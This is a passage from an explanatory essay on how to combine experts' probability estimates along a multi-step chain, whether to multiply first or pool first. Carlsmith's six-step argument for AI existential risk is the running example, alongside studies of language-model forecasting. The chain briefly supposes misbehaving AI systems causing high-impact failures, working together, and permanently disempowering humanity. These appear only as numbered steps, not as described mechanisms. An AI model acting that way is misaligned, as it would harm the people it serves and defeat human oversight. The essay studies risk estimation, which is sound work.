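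For the other models, neither route was always better. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's two answers differed widely, the split answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error in such cases. On combinations of claims, Claude and DeepSeek tended to give higher direct answers than split ones, as people do, while Gemini tended to give lower ones. For every model, direct answers were on average two to five times further from the truth when the two routes differed widely than when they agreed. However, Potash used only events with true probabilities between 10% and 90%, so the experiment didn't cover the rare events on which people do worst.

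Splitting questions has also helped with real forecasts, but without multiplication. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, took 500 questions about events in late 2025 and had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before forecasting the main question. With the subquestions, Gemini's Brier score (the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) fell from 0.141 to 0.132. The forecasts with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of resamples of the questions.

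The improvement of about 6% may come more from the extra research than from the splitting. The subquestions added searches, which were made two days after the main ones. In a separate test of GPT-5.1 in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), simply running the forecaster ten times and combining the answers reduced the Brier score by 6.6%.

Choosing good subquestions is difficult. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the questions their forecasts would depend on, for 59 basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions the models named had little relation to the points on which repeated forecasts of the same event disagreed.

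### Making inconsistent answers agree

If an expert's total doesn't match the product of their steps, at least one of the figures has to change. As the 1978 report *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments* observes, decision analysis requires the figures to agree but doesn't specify how to reconcile them. One mechanical solution is to make the forecasts consistent by changing them as little as possible. Yuan and colleagues tried this on 1,587 questions and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A language model with no special training also produced perfectly consistent forecasts, but its Brier score was 4.0% worse than before.

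The best results came from a small model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast before changing it. It cut the Brier score by 9.3%, even though it left some inconsistencies in place. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. So most of the gain came from working out which forecast had the weaker grounds, which an analyst with only an expert's numbers can't do. The repairs also involved simpler rules than the chain rule, such as making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

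Another idea is to give more weight to forecasters whose answers are consistent. Among language models, Paleka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 to 0.78 between failing the three-step check and forecasting badly, though more capable models may be better at both consistency and forecasting. Forcing a model to be consistent on other checks did not reliably improve its forecasts. Among people, Wright, Bolger and Rowe report two studies, from 1988 and 1994, that found no relation between consistency and calibration. A match between an AI expert's direct estimate and the product of their step estimates is therefore a poor reason to give that expert more weight.

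### From spinners to a six-step chain

The finding that people are bad at multiplying in their heads carries over best. A chain of six steps is harder than a set of three spinners, so an expert who directly estimates the chance that all six happen will probably go too high if the true figure is very small. The superforecasters' final answers fit this, with a median total of 1% when the product of their medians was 0.2%. Similarly, Fischhoff's more careful participants gave 1.5% for an event with a true chance of 0.2%. The comparison is rough because the superforecasters' figures are medians, not one person's answers. The spinner results explain much less of the gap between Kokotajlo's stated 65% and his product of 43.5%, since careful participants made only small errors on the more likely events.

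The experiments are a poor guide to whether the step estimates are right. Each spinner's chance of stopping in the black was the same whatever the other spinners did, so participants never had to imagine a world in which several surprising things had already happened, which is where Yudkowsky expects the largest errors. The studies of real forecasts did use conditional probabilities, but for short-term events in a familiar world. For example, Wright asked participants whether the pound would fall below one dollar within two months. Forecasters can use a long record of exchange rates to answer that, but they have no comparable record for estimating the chance of permanent disempowerment after AI causes a trillion dollars of damage.

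Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude that when nobody can check the forecasts, an analyst can only make sure that they are consistent. For a chain like Carlsmith's, that means showing experts the product of their step estimates next to their direct estimate and asking what explains the difference. An expert who had never multiplied the steps may want to lower the direct estimate. One who was thinking of routes outside the six steps can keep both figures, because they describe different events. An expert who imagines that the first four steps have already happened, and now finds the fifth much more likely, should raise the probability of that step.

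## Which order should be used, and when?

The right order depends on why the experts disagree, which an analyst can rarely tell from their numbers alone. Multiplying first suits cases where experts hold competing views of how AI will develop and the analyst doesn't know which view is right. Pooling first suits cases where experts know about different steps, or where their errors at one step are independent of their errors at another.

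### The case for multiplying first

An expert's estimate for a late step depends on how that expert imagines the earlier steps happening. Anon 1, who counted on early warnings, gave Carlsmith's high-impact failures a 10% chance, but gave disempowerment a 90% chance if those failures happened. These estimates are consistent, because such failures would mean the warnings hadn't worked. Aschenbrenner, who thought people could correct such failures, gave the same two steps 65% and 20%.

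For these two steps together, Anon 1's answers multiply to 9% and Aschenbrenner's to 13%, with a mean of 11%. Averaging each step first gives 37.5% and 55%, which multiply to 20.6%, well above either person's own estimate. The result is higher because it also pairs Aschenbrenner's 65% with Anon 1's 90%, although neither of them expects failures to be both common and nearly always fatal.

The mixed view can be right even if nobody holds it, because any six conditional probabilities make a consistent chain, and a group can know things that none of its members knows. The mixing is a mistake only if Anon 1's 90% would change in a world where failures are common. That seems likely here, but less likely for a step such as whether permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe.

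Multiplying first also lets each expert check the product of their own six answers and correct it if it seems wrong, whereas no single person can do that for a chain of group averages.

### The case for pooling first

Few people know as much about the economics of AI as about the difficulty of aligning it. Pooling first lets an analyst give more weight to the people who know each step and use answers from experts who skip some steps. Being able to use incomplete answers matters more in larger models. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors in several models of AI-assisted attacks. One ransomware model has ten factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so it requires 50 best guesses from every expert, along with ranges and reasons. To reduce the work, the researchers didn't ask about factors with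 a baseline probability of at least 85%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise merges the experts' opinions about a quantity into one distribution before entering that distribution in a network.

Pooling first also reduces random error. Suppose n experts answer m steps. Their answers are right on average, with unrelated errors that have a standard deviation equal to a fraction c of the true value. With the arithmetic mean, both orders then give the right figure on average, but their standard deviations, as fractions of the true product, differ:

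Multiply first: √(((1 + c²)ᵐ − 1) / n)

Pool first: √((1 + c²/n)ᵐ − 1)

For ten experts, six steps and a c of 50%, multiplying first gives a standard deviation of 53% and pooling first gives 40%. Pooling first does better because it averages out much of the error before multiplication compounds it. If c is only 20%, the standard deviations are 16.3% and 15.6%, so the advantage almost disappears.

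Correlated answers don't automatically favour multiplying first either. Suppose the true probability is 50% at each of six steps, so the chain has a 1.6% chance. Half the experts are pessimistic by temperament and answer 60% at every step, and the other half are optimistic and answer 40%. Pooling first gives the correct 1.6%, but multiplying first gives 2.5%. One reader of Bates's survey therefore asked whether people's answers are correlated mainly because of errors in reasoning, which mixing the answers would help remove, or because of the structure of the situation, which an analyst should preserve.

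Another argument for pooling first is that pooled steps show where a group disagrees. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts first answer alone, and the researchers then direct the group discussion towards the parameters with the widest disagreement, without requiring anyone to change an answer or join a consensus. This is a good use of the answers to each step, but it isn't a reason to multiply the pooled steps, because an analyst can hold the same discussion and still multiply each expert's final answers before pooling.

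### Two rival pictures

Suppose one expert thinks AI abilities will jump suddenly and gives each of six steps a 90% probability. Another thinks abilities will grow gradually and gives each step 20%. Exactly one of them is right about everything, and the analyst thinks each is equally likely to be right.

Of 1,000 possible histories, the sudden picture is right in 500, and 53% of those (0.9 to the sixth power), or about 266, end in catastrophe. In the 500 histories where the gradual picture is right, the expected number of catastrophes is about 0.03. The correct probability is therefore 26.6%, which is the result of multiplying first and then taking the arithmetic mean. Pooling first gives 55% at each step and 2.8% overall. This is too low because it gives the two pictures equal weight at every step, even though the sudden picture is right in nearly all the histories that pass the first five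 steps.

The 26.6% also depends on giving each picture an equal chance of being right. If the analyst gave the sudden picture only a 20% chance, the answer would be 10.6%. With a larger panel, an equal-weight average treats the share of experts who hold a picture as the probability that it is right. This is hard to defend if nine out of ten of the experts had the same teachers.

Sometimes it is better not to pool at all. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river rehabilitation, says that large differences between experts may come from different schools of thought, and that it may be best to analyse how each affects a decision separately. Here, that would mean reporting 53% for one view and 0.006% for the other, and asking which actions make sense under both.

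### Six specialists

Now suppose six specialists each know one step. The true probability is 80% at every step, so the chain has a 26.2% chance. Each specialist gives the correct 80% for the step they know and guesses 50% for the other five.

Multiplying first gives every specialist the same product, 2.5%, so any pooling rule that respects unanimity also gives 2.5%, about a tenth of the right answer, 26.2%. Pooling first with equal weights hardly helps, since each step has one informed answer and five guesses. To get the right answer, the analyst has to know who the specialists are and take each step from the right one. Letting people leave steps blank has the same effect. Each step then has one informed answer, but nobody has answered every step, so nobody can multiply first.

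| Method | Two rival pictures | Six specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 26.6% | 26.2% |
| Multiply first, arithmetic mean | 26.6% | 2.5% |
| Multiply first, geometric mean of odds | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Pool first, arithmetic mean | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Pool first, geometric mean of odds | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Take each step from its specialist | No specialists | 26.2% |

The arithmetic mean is 55% at every step in both cases, so someone who sees only the averages can't tell the cases apart and will be wrong by a factor of nearly ten in both.

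The specialists also need to tell each other more than their probabilities. Suppose the specialist on disempowerment would answer 90% if the misbehaving AI systems were working together and 10% if they weren't. The specialist on failures thinks they would be working together in a fifth of cases, so the right answer is 26% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). If the specialist on disempowerment instead assumes they would be working together in half of cases, the answer is 50%, which nearly doubles the total.

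### Matching the calculation to the source of the answers

Tammet and colleagues make a similar point about pooling rules for a single question. They set up artificial worlds in which they know how two sources arrive at their numbers, then work out which rule gives the correct probability.

Averaging is correct when the estimates apply to alternative cases. For example, a question about "Cambridge" could refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, and a claim has a 30% chance of being true under one and an 80% chance under the other, its overall chance is 55%.

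Multiplying odds is correct when the sources have independent evidence about the same case and started from the same probability. Suppose one AI model is given an image and another is given the accompanying text. Each starts at 50% and reaches 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying gives combined odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, while averaging would give 80%.

If the shared starting probability isn't 50%, the analyst also has to divide by the starting odds to avoid counting them twice. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25%. The combined probability is 10% if they started at 50%, but 50% if they started at 10%. No rule that uses only the two final probabilities can get both cases right.

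The geometric mean of odds is exact in more unusual situations, such as when both sources repeat the same evidence, or when both square the odds that their separate evidence supports. A source does the latter if it reports 16 to 1 when its evidence supports 4 to 1.

Tammet and colleagues measure the loss from using a wrong rule by imagining someone who bets according to it. A loss of one bit per bet means that each bet typically halves the bettor's money relative to that of someone who knows the correct probability. The geometric mean of odds loses only 0.002 bits per bet when the sources describe alternative cases, but averaging loses 0.089 bits per bet when they have independent evidence. After 100 bets, the larger loss leaves the bettor with 1/478 of the money they could have had.

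The loss can be far larger for AI risk because the experts' totals are much further apart. If Aida and Bjorn are equally likely to be right, the correct figure is 47%, and using the 0.4% from the geometric mean of odds instead loses about 2.8 bits on a single bet.

Tammet and colleagues mostly study two reports on a yes-or-no question and assume that the analyst knows how the reports arose. They don't pool several experts' answers along a chain, and they leave the use of the rules inside longer calculations to future work. But their reasoning does extend to chains if one asks whether the same unknown fact decides who is right at every step.

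If one unknown fact decides which expert is right at every step, the alternatives are the experts' whole chains of estimates, and the analyst should multiply each chain and then average the products. If a separate unknown fact decides who is right at each step, and these facts are independent, the analyst should average the estimates at each step and then multiply the averages. All combinations of experts are equally likely in this case, as in Bates's shuffled runs.

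Pooling first is also better when experts have independent evidence about separate steps, but the pooling must be done by multiplying odds. Suppose two experts start at 50% for each of two independent steps. Each then finds separate evidence that raises their estimate for the first step to 80%, and neither learns anything about the second. Multiplying their odds for the first step gives a probability of 94%, and multiplying that by the second step's 50% gives the correct total, 47%.

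Multiplying first gives each expert a total of 40%, up from a shared starting total of 25%. Combining the odds of those totals and correcting for the shared start gives 57%, which is impossible because the total can't exceed the second step's 50% chance. The rule works for totals only if the experts' evidence is independent even when the chain fails. But a failed chain may have stopped at either step, so one expert's evidence about the first step helps to predict the other's.

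| Where the answers come from | Calculation that fits |
|---|---|
| One expert is right about the whole chain, but nobody knows which | Multiply first, arithmetic mean |
| One expert is right at each step, and being right at one step is unrelated to being right at another | Pool first, arithmetic mean |
| Experts have independent evidence about separate steps and started from the same probabilities | Pool first by multiplying odds, correcting for the shared start |
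| Each step has a known specialist | Use the specialist's answer at each step, then multiply |

Real panels usually mix these. An expert can be wrong about the general picture and still know more than anyone else about one step.

### A default rule and its exception

An analyst who doesn't know where the answers come from could default to the geometric mean of odds, which is popular among forecasters and has a good record. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real data, perhaps because it gives more weight to experts' very low probabilities. On 856 Metaculus questions, the weighted geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the weighted median and 0.122 for the weighted arithmetic mean.

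These results come from single questions, so they can't tell an analyst which order to use for a chain.

Supporters of this default make an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and average their probabilities instead. For example, one forecast of when transformative AI will arrive might assume that it will resemble today's language models, and another that it will come from emulating human brains. Each forecast applies only if its assumption is true, so the analyst should weight it by the probability of that assumption. For a chain of conditional estimates, this means multiplying within each model first and then taking the arithmetic mean of the products, because each product belongs to one set of assumptions.

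It is harder to decide whether the exception covers people. The default is meant for experts who give all-things-considered views, which already allow for the chance that their critics are right. An expert who answers every step from a single theory is more like one of the exclusive models. Asking experts which kind of answer they gave would help, but many probably couldn't say.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the arithmetic mean as the default for people too. It argues that averaging is correct when one expert has taken everything into account and the others add nothing, but nobody can tell which expert that is. It also argues that a more extreme probability need not rest on stronger evidence. For example, one expert might give every possible sequence of 20 coin tosses the same chance, about one in a million, while another gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert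 needs special knowledge of the coin, even though 10% is the less extreme probability.

A commenter replied with a lottery example. If nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at one in ten, the average is about 1%, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter simulated experts who see the same stream of information but stop watching at different times. Those who watch longest know the most and tend to give the most extreme answers, so in a wide range of settings, averaging the logarithms of the odds did better than averaging the probabilities.

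The order can matter more than the pooling rule. In another example, two experts put an institution's annual chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%, which imply expected lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years. If the experts are equally likely to be right, the institution's expected lifetime is 505 years. Averaging the annual chances first gives 5.05%, and a lifetime of about 20 years. Taking the geometric mean of odds first gives about 1%, and a lifetime of about 100 years. When one expert's whole view is right, it is safer to calculate the quantity of interest for each expert and then average the results.

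### A mixed proposal

In the discussion of Bates's survey, a critic suggested using both geometric and arithmetic means. The analyst would pool the experts' estimates of each step with a geometric mean, but keep a distribution around the result to show its uncertainty. The analyst would then carry those distributions through the chain, take the arithmetic mean of the resulting probabilities, and act on that figure.

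This proposal uses the geometric mean to pool the experts' answers, which it treats as noisy readings of one unknown value. It then uses the arithmetic mean to turn the remaining uncertainty into fair betting odds, for the reason given in the earlier two-coin example. This division seems sensible, and it avoids treating a best guess as certain.

This still doesn't settle which order to use. Suppose the pooled value at each of six steps is 50%, with equal chances that the true value is 20% or 80%. If the uncertainty at each step is independent, the arithmetic mean of the product is 1.6%. If one unknown fact makes all six values low or all six high, the mean is 13.1%. The critic assumed independence in an example with two parameters, but for AI risk the analyst would have to decide how strongly the uncertainties are correlated. That requires the same judgement about shared causes as choosing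 whether to multiply or pool first.

### How to report a group estimate

Readers can make that judgement for themselves only if they have enough of the data. A researcher who collects estimates for a chain should therefore:

1. Publish every expert's answer to every step, along with their reasons, and leave blanks blank. Cooke (2007) describes structured expert judgement as an attempt to put the process under transparent rules and treat the answers as scientific data. Experts who want to stay anonymous can appear under a number, as long as it links their answers across the steps. Any adjustment, such as Bates's replacement of 0% with 1%, should appear next to the original answer.
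2. Ask for a direct estimate of the same catastrophe, with the same deadline, before showing experts the product of their steps and asking about any difference.
3. Ask the experts which steps they know best, and whether they would trust a rival's later answers more if an early step they had doubted came true. Their replies help to distinguish specialists from people with rival pictures.
4. Calculate both orders for the same people under at least two rules, such as the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds.
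5. Explain the gap by naming the steps and the people that cause most of it, and give the reason for choosing one figure as the headline.

In the cybersecurity project, the researchers could try both orders with little extra work wherever the nine experts answered the same questions. They could run each model nine times, once with each expert's answers, and compare the average result with the result from pooled inputs.

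For the ten sets of answers to Carlsmith's six steps, the arithmetic mean gives 10.6% when multiplying first and 5.6% when pooling first. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.5% and 4.7%, respectively. The 10.6% is the strongest candidate for the headline figure if one of the ten people is roughly right about the whole chain. That is more plausible than different people being experts on different steps, because all ten answered every step and several of the largest disagreements extend across the whole argument. But using 10.6% also means treating the ten as equally likely to be right, even though they are not a random sample.

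How much the gap matters depends on the decision. In a standard model that Tammet and colleagues use, a precaution is worth buying if its cost, as a share of the loss it would prevent, is below the probability of that loss. If a precaution costs 8% of the loss, it is worth buying under the arithmetic mean only when multiplying comes first. At 3%, it is worth buying under the geometric mean of odds only when pooling comes first. At 1%, it is worth buying under all four figures.
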